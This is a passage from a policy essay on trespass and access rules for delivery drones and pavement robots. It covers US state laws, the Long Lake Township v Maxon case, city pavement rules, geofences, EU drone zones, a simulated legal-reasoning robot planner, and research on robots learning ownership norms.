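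A 200-foot rule avoids much of this problem, because a drone can cruise above the line and come down only over a customer's land. But it would not satisfy the people in the poll who refused, because the flights they rejected were already at 200 feet or more. Skorup also suggests sending drones along public roads. In *The Growing Legal Controversy About Drone Trespass*, he notes that more than 20 states let state or local authorities lease the air above roads. The state could then give permission as a single landlord and charge for it. Drones would lose some of the advantage of flying in a straight line, and people who live on main roads would get most of the noise.

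### The Maxons' yard

Courts have had few chances to decide whether a low drone flight is a trespass, and the best-known case, between a local government and a landowner, ended without an answer. Long Lake Township, in northern Michigan, sued Todd Maxon in 2007 over salvaged vehicles on his land, and they settled. In 2016 neighbours complained that the Maxons were storing too much junk. Trees and buildings hid most of it from the road, so the township hired a contractor, who photographed the property with a drone three times in 2017 and 2018. He swore that he had stayed below 400 feet, as FAA rules require. The township sued again using the pictures, which the Maxons asked the court to exclude as the product of an illegal search.

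The trial judge refused, but the Michigan Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *Long Lake Township v Maxon* (2021). The majority held that people can reasonably expect privacy from drone surveillance of their property, so the township needed a warrant or a recognised exception. According to a State Bar of Michigan summary, the court also reasoned that drones fly below what people usually regard as public airspace, so flying one at a legal height over someone's land without permission or a warrant "would reasonably be expected to constitute a trespass". The judges were sympathetic to owners but thought it "unworkable and futile" to set a precise altitude, so they would have given owners a less definite boundary than Skorup's 200 feet.

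Skorup welcomed the decision as the first in which an appellate court had recognised landowners' air rights in a drone case. The Michigan Supreme Court vacated it in 2022 and told the Court of Appeals to decide first whether the exclusionary rule, which keeps illegally obtained evidence out of some trials, applied to a zoning dispute. A different panel held that it did not. The Supreme Court agreed in *Long Lake Township v Maxon* (2024), reasoning that courts use the rule mainly to deter police misconduct in criminal cases, and that the township was only seeking an order to stop the salvage work.

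The township could therefore use its photographs, and the Michigan Supreme Court did not decide whether taking them was an unconstitutional search. In a footnote, the court acknowledged uncertainty about how trespass law applies to low drone flights and left that question "for another day". In *Peeping Town*, Stuart Massa (2025) argues that the court should have decided the search question. The trespass question matters more for delivery companies, since the constitutional limits on searches apply to governments and their agents. The 2021 remarks show how some judges think about drones over private land, but those remarks are no longer law in Michigan.

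### Distance, height and events

State legislatures have passed restrictions without waiting for the courts. These restrictions apply under different conditions, so what an operator has to know before a flight also differs.

| State | Trigger | Consequence | Position of a delivery company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Entering a property and coming within 50 feet of a dwelling, to harass someone or after actual notice to desist | Misdemeanour | Exempt if federal regulations authorise the flight and it is otherwise lawful |
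| Nevada | Flying below 250 feet over private land without consent | Civil claim for trespass | Exempt during take-off and landing, or if licensed and not unreasonably interfering with existing use |
| California | Flying within 400 feet of an outdoor ticketed event or amusement park | $500 fine | Exempt with FAA authority for commercial flights beyond line of sight |
| Arizona | Flying within a mile of a ticketed event | Misdemeanour | Needs the event's written consent |

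Virginia's rule comes closest to how neighbours deal with each other. The Virginia General Assembly's *HB 1726* (2025), which restates the state's drone trespass law and adds protection for defence contractors, lets a drone come near a house until somebody objects. Only actual notice counts, so the householder has to find the operator and tell them. Anyone lawfully on the property can consent, so read literally, the bill lets a lodger invite a drone even after the owner has told its operator to keep it away.

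The Nevada rule is based on height, which a drone can measure more easily than it can detect an objection. But the Federalist Society article describes exceptions that still require the judgment a height limit was meant to avoid. For example, a licensed operator may fly lower if the flight does not unreasonably interfere with how the owner already uses the land. Skorup thinks the state may be giving away property that belongs to landowners.

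California's drone restriction, AB 2113, covers professional music, sports and performing arts events at gated venues that hold at least 1,000 people, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 2113* (2026). The state Assembly gave the bill its final approval by 76 votes to 0 in August 2026, and the governor signed it on 20 September, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2113* (2026). The ticket company Live Nation backed the bill. Its sponsor, Tina McKinnor, told Magill that it would protect the audience and the venues' intellectual property (*California Passes 400-Foot Drone Restriction for Concerts, Raising FAA Pre-Emption Questions*, 2026).

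The statute excludes events that FAA restrictions already cover, which avoids duplication but may make the law easier to challenge. Mickey Osterreicher, a lawyer for the National Press Photographers Association, told Magill that the bill regulates airspace the FAA has chosen not to restrict, and that it could stop a journalist from making a flight that federal rules allow. A state defending the law would need to show that its purpose is not flight safety, which is harder when the sponsor has cited safety as a reason for it.

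Arizona passed its own event law the same year. According to the Arizona House of Representatives' *SB 1160* summary, it forbids intentional flights within a mile of a ticketed entertainment event, horizontally or vertically, with a few exceptions such as utility staff on official business. Measured from a single point, a one-mile radius covers about 174 times as much ground as a 400-foot radius. Flying a delivery drone half a mile from a concert would be lawful in California but could be a crime in Arizona.

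The other three states largely exempt authorised delivery companies, so their laws apply mostly to hobbyists, photographers and people who mean to harass someone. The poll respondents, however, were worried about frequent flights by large retailers. The exemptions may help the statutes survive a challenge under federal law, but they leave householders with little say over a licensed fleet.

### Who manages the pavement

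The public may use a pavement and the city usually manages it, so the council has more control over it than the owners of the houses alongside. This control doesn't depend on measuring air rights. Cities have used it in very different ways.

San Francisco set tight limits on robots in December 2017, after Supervisor Norman Yee had proposed a complete ban. Each company could test up to three robots, with no more than nine in the whole city. The robots had to stay in certain industrial areas, on pavements at least six feet wide, at no more than three miles an hour and with a person nearby. These rules make a serious accident unlikely, but they also make it hard to run a business, because the company still has to pay someone to walk with each robot and cannot go where most of the customers live.

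Toronto went further in 2021 and banned the robots from pavements and cycle lanes. Its accessibility advisory committee had supported a ban because of the danger to people with limited mobility or sight. A ban is simple to follow and enforce, but the city gets no local evidence about whether a better-designed robot would be acceptable.

Chicago's council authorised a pilot programme for delivery robots in 2022. Some aldermen, who each represent one of the city's 50 wards, have put holds on robots in their own wards. This brings the decision close to the people affected. But customers can lose the service because of which ward they live in, and a robot may have to go around a ward to get from a restaurant to a customer.

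Other cities have chosen tools that are easier to adjust. Glendale imposed a pause in 2026, which gives officials time to write rules before fleets grow. West Hollywood charges fees, which can pay for inspections. A charge for each robot would also discourage companies from leaving idle machines on the street. Boston has opted for a trial. A trial's value depends on what the city measures and whether it has decided beforehand what result would end the trial.

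### Blocked ramps

Disabled people have made some of the strongest complaints. A wheelchair user crossing a road can often get back onto the pavement only by the ramp cut into the kerb. A wheeled robot needs the same ramp and tends to wait there for a gap in the traffic. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, reported that a delivery robot had blocked the ramp as she tried to get off a busy road. The university temporarily suspended its trial of the robots. In West Hollywood in 2025, Mark Chaney, who uses a mobility scooter, filmed a robot that moved across his path and stopped, and the two collided.

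A robot can obstruct a pavement even when it behaves as designed. US accessibility standards generally require a clear path at least 36 inches wide. A two-foot-wide robot stopped on a five-foot pavement leaves exactly that much, but only if it is right at the edge and there is no bin or lamp post beside it. Two robots meeting there would leave only one foot. San Francisco's six-foot minimum leaves more room beside one robot, but two side by side would still leave too little.

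These incidents show that the problem is real, but not how often it happens. To work that out, a city would need the number of blocked ramps, near misses and trips. Companies know how many trips their robots make, but complaints undercount the incidents because many people who have to wait or go into the road will never report it. In Chicago, Josh Robertson started a petition in 2025 asking the city to suspend its pilot until it had released safety and accessibility findings, and thousands of people signed. Their request is reasonable whatever one thinks of the robots. A company that uses a public pavement for a trial should expect to report what happens there, and a low count of incidents would help its case more than assurances do.

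### The cost of a patchwork and the loudest residents

Opponents of local control, like the drone companies, reply that a patchwork of rules is expensive. Ward-level holds add to the cost because a company has to keep more than one map for the same city. Small companies would find this harder than large ones, which can spread the legal work over more deliveries, so local control could favour the big retailers that its supporters distrust. Good public data would make it cheaper to find out where robots may go, but it would not help with rules that require different hardware or a person beside every machine.

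The second part of the reply is that local decisions reflect the views of whoever turns up. Someone who has nearly tripped over a robot has a stronger reason to email her alderman than someone who gets lunch a little more cheaply. Rule's poll gives this worry some support. Among people aged 18 to 29, 54% thought the FAA should be able to authorise low delivery flights over the objections of local officials and landowners, compared with 25% of those aged 65 or older. If older residents are more likely to attend meetings, opponents will be overrepresented among the people a council hears from. Disabled people have interests on both sides, because some who fear a blocked ramp may also depend on deliveries.

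Local opposition is hard to dismiss as the work of a few people, however, because large majorities of respondents in the same polls wanted local powers. National rules also attract vocal advocates, most of whom have lawyers. The better response to unrepresentative meetings is to survey residents properly and publish incident data. A city that did both could justify a strict rule in one district and a loose one in another. The case for local control is strongest where the harm stays local, as with a crowded pavement or a noisy landing site, and weakest for matters such as battery standards, where a robot presents much the same risk in every city.

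### A robot that starts with every property closed

Under exclusion by default, a robot would treat private land as closed unless someone with authority had opened it. Most of the design work would go into a record of permissions. Besides property boundaries, the robot would need data on who had agreed, to which route and hours, and whether they had since changed their mind. If the record were missing or out of date, the robot would stay out. If access were the default, the robot would go in, and the householder would have to find out which company to contact.

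A 200-foot rule would favour drones that climb over the depot, cruise above 200 feet and descend in a narrow column over the customer's land. A drone over the centre of a plot 40 feet wide has 20 feet on either side, minus half its own width, any error in its position and the distance a gust might push it. The company might have to refuse customers with small gardens, or ask the neighbours for permission. The drone would also have to measure its height from the ground below it, as the Senate bill does, and not from where it took off. If it stays 250 feet above the level of the depot and the land rises by 100 feet, it is only 150 feet above the ground.

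A delivery robot on the pavement would need less precision but more information about custom. A strict default would keep it off every garden path unless it had an express invitation, whereas a human courier has an implied licence to walk to the door. This restriction would do little to hinder ordinary deliveries, because the order itself can give permission, and few householders would object to losing uninvited visits.

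Some designs could reduce the burden on both sides. A shared register would let a householder refuse or admit robots once instead of writing to every company, but it would reveal something about each home listed and would need protection. Virginia's notice rule suggests another feature, a visible number or voice channel through which a person can tell the operator to remove the robot. The software would then have to record the refusal for that property and share it with the rest of the fleet so that other robots stay away too.

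## The case for rules that robots can execute

A shared register of householders' wishes is one part of a larger idea that everyone with authority over robots should publish their rules as data. A robot entering a new district would load the local rules and apply them without an engineer having to rewrite its software. This would ease the dispute over national versus local control, because cities could keep different rules without every company having to read every by-law.

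*Robot-Friendly Cities* (Loke, 2019) proposes in one sentence that robots "might download different local behavioural rules" as they work in different areas. Seng Loke, a computer scientist at Deakin University in Australia, gives the example of a robot that cleans footpaths. Regulations limit its hours and its area, and social norms require it to slow down or stop for people walking past, as a human cleaner would. Limits on hours and area are easy to put in a file, but politeness is much harder to specify. Loke does not say who would publish the rules, in what format, or what a robot should do if its copy is wrong.

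One difficulty is that the same rule has to work in very different places. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) deals with this by separating an abstract norm from its meaning in a particular setting. It writes norms in terms of roles, actions and objects, as in "must (buyer, pay, seller)", and uses a separate "grounding" to tie each term to something real. When children play football in a meadow, for example, two trees become the goalposts and a boy called Tom becomes the goalkeeper. A team of robots can play under the same norms with a different grounding.

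The meaning of a norm in a given setting is the set of all sequences of events that satisfy it. For example, the norm "the customer pays before the waiter serves" covers every sequence in which payment comes before service. The software checks a plan by testing whether its sequence of events is in every norm's set. Tomic and his co-authors show how to turn this test into a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a program looks for values that meet a list of conditions.

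This would be useful for local rules because a state could publish the norm that delivery robots stay out of private gardens without permission, and each town could supply the map of gardens and the list of what counts as permission. But much of the difficulty would then lie in the grounding, because someone still has to decide whether a strip of grass beside the pavement is a garden. The framework can check a plan once it has a grounding, but Tomic and colleagues treat finding one as a separate problem. They also give each machine only one role at a time, which is awkward for a delivery robot that is both a courier and, because its camera is running, a recorder.

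### Geofences

The simplest executable rule is a geofence. DJI, the dominant Chinese maker of consumer drones, introduced its version in 2013. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the user through an app and would not enter a restricted area. DJI was then adding the FAA's temporary restrictions, such as those over stadiums during events, so the map could change from day to day.

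A geofence can store a shape, a height and a period of time, but it does not show who is flying or why. A hard block therefore also stops a pilot who has permission, unless the maker provides a way to unlock it.

DJI stopped blocking flights in no-fly zones in the United States on 13 January 2025 (DJI, 2025). Its apps now show FAA data instead of the company's own, and the former no-fly zones have become "enhanced warning zones", where the app alerts the pilot, who decides whether to fly. DJI had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier. The company argued that regulators hold the operator responsible, and that official maps and remote identification of drones had improved since 2013. That is a fair description of the law, but the change removes a safeguard against pilots who ignore warnings.

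The change also shows how much a voluntary geofence depends on its maker. ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States* puts DJI's market share at 70%, so its software update changed what a great many drones would do near an airport. No legislature or regulator had to approve it. In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission barred new foreign-made drones from the US market on security grounds, so how future models behave there will depend more on other manufacturers.

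The FAA's proposal for flight restrictions around sensitive sites would produce rules that a drone could follow using a geofence. sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) describes each restriction as a "virtual no trespassing sign" that would generally extend from the ground up to 400 feet and stay within the facility's property lines. A drone can check its position against those boundaries. But only critical facilities could apply for a restriction, so householders could not get one over their gardens.

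### Europe's published drone zones

The European Union already requires governments to publish some local rules as data. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) defines a geographical zone as airspace where a national authority facilitates, restricts or excludes drone flights. The authority may set up a zone to protect safety, privacy, personal data, security or the environment. Article 15 requires member states to publish their zones, with the dates on which they apply, in a "common unique digital format". EUROCAE's *Technical Specification for Geographical Zones and U-Space data provision and exchange* (2024) sets out how to structure and exchange the data.

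Drone zones can have entry and flight conditions as well as boundaries. According to the UK CAA's *Article 15 Operational conditions for UAS geographical zones*, the version Britain kept after leaving the EU, the government may set environmental standards for flights in a zone. The government may also admit only certain classes of drone, or only drones with particular equipment.

The drone's geo-awareness function compares its position with the zones and alerts the pilot before the drone crosses a boundary. Manufacturers must fit it to drones in classes C1 to C3. In Germany, manufacturers with an account can download the zone data from the national air traffic control company, according to the federal drone portal's *Interface for drone manufacturers*. Parrot's *How to use the Geoawareness feature in FreeFlight 7?* describes a version that shows an orange alert 10 seconds before the drone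 enters a restricted area and that the pilot can turn off in the settings.

The function uses less information than governments are allowed to publish. A draft of the technical standard, ASD-STAN's *Aerospace series Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2023), covers a zone's horizontal and vertical boundaries and the times when it applies. It adds guidelines on zones that require notification or authorisation, but leaves out the other conditions. So if a government closed a valley to drones that failed a noise standard, the function could warn that the valley was a zone without working out whether this drone was allowed in. The draft also assumes that zone data will not need updating during a flight. The final standard came out in March 2026. Geofencing, where the drone turns away by itself, is still optional in that version, according to iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series*.

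All of this depends on a pilot who can act on an alert, and the regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. The drone classes that must have the function are also mainly for the EU's "open" category, in which the pilot generally has to keep the drone in sight and may not drop anything from it. A company that wants to deliver parcels beyond the pilot's sight normally needs an authorisation from the national authority. Its drones must still comply with the zones, but the company has to arrange for its own software to ensure this.

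The published data often lacks legal authority too. The Irish Aviation Authority's *UAS Geographical Zones* offers a file in the required format but warns that it is for reference only and not for navigation. A map of European zones from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, contains test data from Ireland and Spain and is not yet suitable for planning flights. The UK CAA tells pilots in its guidance that the official aeronautical information service is the primary source, whatever a manufacturer's app shows. A drone can therefore follow its file perfectly and still break the law, and its operator will be held responsible. The case for executable rules would be much stronger if governments made the data binding, or at least protected operators who relied on it.

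The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) promises to help member states improve how they define and publish zones, and to study the technical conditions for geofences that keep drones out of sensitive areas. It also raises the possibility of requiring geo-awareness on all drones above 100 grams.

### Traffic orders and an owner's consent

Road rules are also moving towards machine-readable form. English councils close streets, set speed limits and reserve loading bays through traffic regulation orders, which are legal documents with lists of places and times. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows ministers to require these details in a standard digital form. A machine-readable order can state the stretch of road, the class of vehicle, the hours and the limit. Exceptions are harder to encode. "Except for access" depends on where the driver is going,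 and a loading exemption depends on what the driver does after stopping. A delivery robot could get its destination from its job sheet, but a camera at the junction could not detect it. The orders mostly concern vehicles on roads, so councils would need to produce similar data for pavements.

None of these formats can record that a householder has agreed to a particular visit. Under the European system the state defines the zones, and even if owners could draw their own, a map would be a poor way to record consent. A customer may want a parcel today and no visits after that, or may let a robot up the path but not let it film the porch. Software that treats its data as fixed throughout a flight will also miss a change of mind as the drone arrives. A usable format would need to include exceptions, an order of priority between conflicting rules, and a way to withdraw permission.

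### From a camera image to a legal verdict

In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) describe building a system with these features and testing it in simulation. A robot arm with a paddle pushes a 9-centimetre cube across a 3×3 grid of cells, each 13.3 centimetres wide. The cube starts in one of the eight outer cells and must reach the cell directly opposite. The direct route always crosses the centre cell, where the rules normally forbid the cube to go.

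The arm works out each push as follows.

1. The planner proposes a push, described by where the paddle starts and how far it moves in each direction.
2. A world model, which is a neural network that predicts the effects of actions, takes the camera image and the arm's own position readings and predicts the situation after the push.
3. Small trained readers called probes extract the cube's position and the colour of a sign beside the grid. The software turns these into simple facts, such as "the cube is in cell 4".
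4. A legal reasoner applies the rules to the facts and works out what they forbid, require or permit.
5. The planner prunes, or discards, any push that it predicts will put the cube somewhere illegal, and goes on planning from the pushes that remain, up to three moves ahead. It chooses the first plan that reaches the goal, or else the one that ends nearest to it.

The arm then makes only the first push of the chosen plan, takes a new image and starts again. The law therefore constrains each movement before the arm makes it, whereas a fine comes afterwards.

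The rules are in defeasible deontic logic, a formal language for duties, prohibitions and permissions in which a stronger rule can defeat a weaker one. A set of laws in this language consists of facts, rules and a ranking that settles conflicts between rules. The ban on the centre cell and its exception look like this:

```
R2:  cube         ⇒[O]  ¬in_cell(4)
R4:  sign(green)  ⇒[P]  in_cell(4)
R4 > R2
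```

The arrow marks a conclusion that normally follows but can be overridden. O stands for an obligation, P for a permission and ¬ for "not". R2 requires any cube to stay out of cell 4, the centre. R4 permits a cube to be there when the sign is green, and the last line gives R4 priority over R2. Without that line, the reasoner could not resolve the conflict between the two rules when the sign is green.

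Rules about entering land often have this structure. A city could publish a rule that robots stay off private paths, and a stronger rule that a robot may use the path of anyone who has ordered a delivery. A third rule, stronger still, could withdraw that permission when the householder refuses. Each new exception needs its own rule and a place in the ranking, but the original ban can stay as it is.

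The language also covers what a robot must do after breaking a rule. R10 requires the robot to stay out of the centre and, if it enters anyway, to leave. The planner then makes the nearest legal cell its new goal. Such repair duties matter for trespass because a robot that switched off after rolling onto a lawn would still be trespassing.

The sign adds a kind of permit system. Near the start of each run it turns yellow, which obliges the arm to take the cube to one of two yellow cells before going on. When the cube arrives, the sign turns green if the cube has stayed out of the centre and red if it has not. A red sign triggers two contradictory duties, to be in the centre and to keep out of it, and another rule then requires the arm to stop.

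### Results from 400 runs

Waldner and colleagues compared three versions of the robot, each in 400 runs covering 50 variations on each of eight tasks. The first ignored the law. The second followed it by pruning illegal pushes. The third applied a penalty for each violation, equal to 6.7 centimetres of progress towards the goal, and broke the law when the shortcut gained more than the penalty took away. A run counted as compliant only if no part of the cube entered an illegal cell.

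The law-following robot complied in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times the rate of the robot without the law. It reached its goal in 66.2% of runs, compared with 99.8% for the robot without the law. Much of that gap came from breaking the law, because a cube that strayed into the centre could turn the sign red and stop the run. The third robot, which resembles what a company would get if it treated fines as a business expense, reached its goal in 95.8% of runs but obeyed the centre-cell ban in only 44.8%.

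The exception worked as intended much of the time. The law-following robot took 7.4% of its opportunities to move the cube into the centre when entry was forbidden, and 53.5% when a green sign permitted it. A simple geofence around the centre would have blocked all of the lawful moves.

In a separate experiment, the researchers added a rule midway through each run. At the third step, they turned the sign white and inserted R11, which required the cube to return to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 112 of those it had been there lawfully under a green sign. The repair duty got 114 of the 152 cubes into a legal cell by the next step, and 329 of the 400 eventually returned to the start.

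This is a fair model of a householder who tells a robot to leave when it is halfway up the path. But the software treated the cube as in violation as soon as the permission ended, while the law usually gives a visitor a reasonable time to leave. A published rule would need to specify that time.

### The perception gap

Most of the remaining violations happened because the robot was wrong about where the cube was or would end up. These errors are part of the perception gap, the difference between what a robot believes when it applies a rule and the actual facts. Waldner's team measured the gap by giving the same planner and rules the cube's true position from the simulator. Compliance rose from 64.7% to 93%, so faulty perception and prediction had lowered it by 28.3 percentage points.

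The size of the errors explains why the reasoner can apply the ban correctly and still approve a push that breaks it. The average error was 3.1 centimetres, but a cube in the middle of its cell has only about 2 centimetres to spare on each side. One push in ten was off by at least 6.7 centimetres, half the width of a cell, and one in a hundred by at least 19 centimetres.

Adding a safety margin, so that the planner treated the cube as 4 centimetres larger on every side, raised compliance to 88.7%, and more runs reached the goal. That closes about 85% of the gap to perfect perception, but the researchers found the margin by trying a range of values and left the choice of the best one to future work. A margin also needs space. A robot 60 centimetres wide on a one-metre garden path has 20 centimetres on each side, so a 25-centimetre margin would prevent it from using the path.

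False alarms are easier to overlook because they break no rule and so don't count against the robot's compliance. The law-following robot triggered the duty to leave the centre 129 times, and in 68 of those cases (53%) the cube had not been in the centre. A delivery robot that made the same mistake could suddenly back away from a garden it had never entered and reverse into someone behind it.

### The interpretation gap

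The interpretation gap is the range of constraints on a robot's motion that could each plausibly express the same legal rule. Even a rule as specific as "keep out of the centre cell" is ambiguous. It could apply to the cube's centre point or to every part of the cube, and either throughout each push or only when the cube has come to rest and the planner observes it again. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs under all four readings.

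| Reading of the ban | Follows the law | Treats violations as a cost | Ignores the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cube, throughout the push | 65.5% | 44.8% | 11.3% |
| Whole cube, at rest | 83.3% | 49.7% | 13.0% |
| Centre point, throughout the push | 94.8% | 55.7% | 13.8% |
| Centre point, at rest | 97.8% | 68.0% | 35.2% |

(The strictest reading gives 65.5% here instead of 64.7% because these scores cover only the centre-cell ban.)

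The law-following robot's compliance ranges from 65.5% to 97.8% for the same movements, depending on how the rules are read. This difference of 32.3 percentage points is larger than the effect of perfect perception. The researchers did not rerun the experiment under each reading, so the table shows how much the scoring matters, but not how the robot would have moved if it had planned for a different test.

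Rules for real robots leave the same choices open. A city that bans delivery robots from a lawn may or may not mean to forbid one wheel from crossing the corner. A drone hovering over a customer's drive may have a rotor above the neighbour's fence. Trespass law favours the strict reading, because sending any object onto someone's land can count as trespass, but a city might sensibly choose a looser one for its own pavements. Waldner's team recommends publishing each rule with the test its drafters intended. That seems right, because otherwise programmers have to interpret the law themselves, probably without telling anyone how they did it.

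### From a cube to a street

The experiment is good evidence that a planner can follow rules with exceptions, priorities and repair duties. Legal reasoning adds almost no delay, since each verdict took 16.6 milliseconds, while planning each push took 12.5 seconds. A robot on a pavement could not wait 12.5 seconds before each movement, so it would need a much faster planner. The system also logs each verdict with the rule and facts behind it, which could help an auditor.

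The compliance figures are a poor guide to how robots would perform on a street. Every task put the forbidden cell on the direct route, so the robot without the law was almost bound to break it. Most delivery trips have a lawful direct route. If an ordinary robot already complied on 90% of its trips, no legal software could multiply that rate by 5.9. An 88.7% success rate would also be poor in daily use, because a fleet making 1,000 trips a day would break the rule on 113 of them.

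The simulation was easier than a street in several ways. Waldner's team locked the cube's rotation, and the simulator changed the sign according to the cube's true position, so a perception error could not produce a false permit. There were no pedestrians, and one small group had written all the laws to suit the grid. The researchers expect further problems when they move the system to a physical robot. A street robot might do better on some measures, since a wide pavement leaves more room for error than a cell barely larger than the cube. The experiment does not show which effect would be larger.

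A bigger difference is the kind of fact the rules depend on. The cube's position and the colour of the sign are visible, so a better camera or model would improve the verdicts. A camera cannot show whether a householder ordered a parcel or who owns a coat, though robots can learn some ownership rules from people. The robot has to get such facts from a record or a person. The logic can then apply the answer correctly and still produce a wrong verdict if the answer is out of date, for example because the order was cancelled an hour ago.

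## The case for learning norms from people

Supporters of norm learning point out that most everyday rules are unwritten, such as keeping off a freshly mopped floor or out of Grandad's armchair. People learn these rules from instructions, frowns and what others do. Norm learning gives a robot some of this ability by having it infer what is allowed or forbidden from instructions, corrections, examples or observed behaviour.

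Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, give the example of a new care home worker who has to work out where to walk without disturbing the residents, when it is all right to change the television channel, and how people line up for snacks. A robot there would face the same problem, and a written list of the rules would soon be out of date. Learning also saves engineers from writing each rule by hand, as they did for the robot arm and its cube.

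### Ownership as a set of probabilities

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built an early system for learning rules about property, which they tested in simulation and demonstrated on a Baxter robot. For each object, the system stores the probability that each person it knows about is an owner. These probabilities can add up to more than one, because two people may own a thing together. The system also keeps permissions for particular objects, such as "don't pick up this pencil", and general rules such as this one:

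```
forbid trash if ownedBy any
```

This rule forbids the robot to throw away anything that somebody owns. If the system is 75% sure that Alexis owns a wallet, and knows of no other possible owner, it puts the chance that the rule protects the wallet at 75%. The robot does not throw the wallet away if that chance is above a threshold the user sets. The robot may do anything that no rule or permission forbids.

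Tan and colleagues point out that someone who stops a robot from picking up a mug by saying "Don't, that's Casey's!" has told it who owns the mug, that it must leave the mug alone, and why. Their system can learn from a single correction like this. If no existing rule covers the case, the system starts with a rule that forbids the action on every object. It then adds conditions, such as an owner, a colour or a place, and looks for a version that covers the new case while wrongly forbidding as few permitted cases as possible. When a person allows something that a rule forbids, the system adds an exception to the rule.

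People can also state a rule directly. The software narrows the rule if it conflicts with permissions they gave earlier, since someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may only mean while they are using it. If nobody has claimed an object, the software guesses the owner from the object's position and colour and how recently each person handled it.

### What a reprimand proves

The system can also reason backwards, from a reprimand to ownership. Suppose the robot puts the chance that someone owns a box at 0.3, and the only rule it knows is the one against throwing away owned things. It tries to throw the box away, and a person says that this is forbidden. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of ownership:

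```
P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)
```

If someone owns the box, the rule applies, so the first term is 1. The robot has no other explanation for a ban, so the chance of a ban was also 0.3. The result is 1 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, and the robot treats ownership as proved.

Suppose there is also a rule against throwing away red objects, and the light is so poor that the box has a 0.5 chance of being red. The robot may then throw the box away only if nobody owns it and it is not red. If colour and ownership are independent, the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the chance of a ban is 0.65. The reprimand now raises the probability of ownership only to 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46, because it may have been about the colour.

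The certainty in the simpler case comes from assuming that the robot knows every possible reason for a reprimand. In practice, people will also stop a robot because it is about to knock over a lamp, or because they want to look in the box first. As a partial safeguard, if more than 10% of people's instructions conflict with its current rules, the system looks for new rules instead of inferring who owns what.

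### Twenty blocks and three owners

Tan's team simulated 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five each, and the other five belonged to nobody. The robot had to learn not to throw away owned blocks, not to pick up one particular person's blocks, and not to collect red ones. The researchers told it what it could do with all, half or a quarter of the blocks, then measured how accurately its learned rules predicted the permissions.

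| What the robot knew about owners | All permissions given | Half given | A quarter given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.995 | 0.945 | 0.787 |
| 40% to 80% certain | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.761 |
| No learning, everything allowed | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.583 |

(The paper describes the middle condition as 75% in one place, but its results give it as half.)

Rules learned from a quarter of the permissions were right almost four times in five, but they often differed considerably in meaning from the true rules. A robot might conclude from a few examples that blue things are off limits, when they are actually off limits because one person owns them all. If somebody else then bought something blue, the robot would wrongly treat it as off limits too.

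In another test, the robot had to throw away every block unless the rules forbade it, with a correction after each mistake. It made 6.32 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. But a robot that refused to throw anything away would have done better, making only five mistakes, one for each ownerless block. The result for collecting blocks is more convincing, because the system made 6.30 mistakes, while allowing everything would have produced 8.75 and refusing everything 11.25.

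### Borrowed cups and shared laptops

Tan's system had no way to represent borrowing, and the last person to handle a thing may not own it. In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) simulated a week in the home of a father, mother and son, with 34 objects and 3,425 interactions. A language model used each person's role and the history of who had used what to score them as a possible owner. A statistical method turned these scores into a set of plausible owners, and the robot asked a question if too much doubt remained.

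The robot identified exactly the right owner or owners for 98.8% of the objects. A simple rule that the last user is the owner was correct for 58.8%, and it did worst on shared objects, at 11.1%. Hashimoto and colleagues present this rule as a version of Tan's method, which is a little unfair because Tan's method also used position, colour and people's own claims.

Most of the improvement came from asking questions. Without them, accuracy fell to 57.4%, slightly below the last-user rule. The robot asked an average of 28.4 questions about 34 objects, so a family could have told it about every object by answering about six more. The experiment also assumed that the robot had reliable information about the family and its habits.

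In *COOL*, Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026) had a Spot robot learn who owned what in a real office by watching people, without asking anyone. Their system records who drinks from a mug or picks up a backpack, and gives repeated use more weight than standing nearby. It can also label an object "shared" or "unknown". In the four tasks that depended on ownership, such as finding a named person's backpack, the robot reached the right object in 90% to 100% of runs, though with only ten runs per task. On three hours of sitcom footage, in which people passed objects around and changed clothes, the system got 84.3% of ownership questions right.

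When the researchers added 50% identity swaps, the sitcom score fell to 50%. The method therefore depends on recognising individual people for weeks or months, which is a lot of surveillance for learning who owns an object such as a mug. Huber and colleagues obtained consent from everyone they recorded and recommend limits on what such systems keep. A robot in a shared building would need visitors' consent too.

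### Learning by watching

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) extend the Bayesian approach from ownership to norms in general. Their learner assumes that everyone around it follows the same norms and otherwise acts in their own interest. If agents that like apples keep walking past ripe ones on a neighbour's land, the learner treats a norm against taking them as more probable, because purely selfish agents would have eaten the apples. It makes this calculation for each of 68 possible norms.

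A newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps in a simulated world with orchards and a river. It learned 83% of the five norms they followed without once being told off, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it inferred were real. Some of the spurious ones repeated a real norm with a different number, and others came from coincidences. For example, the agents cleaned the river so regularly that it never got very dirty, so the newcomer concluded that moving around was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty.

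Over-learning of this kind usually makes a robot more cautious on private land, since it will stay out if it has never seen anyone use the gate. On public land it could deprive people of a useful service, because the robot would treat a right of way that few walkers use as closed.

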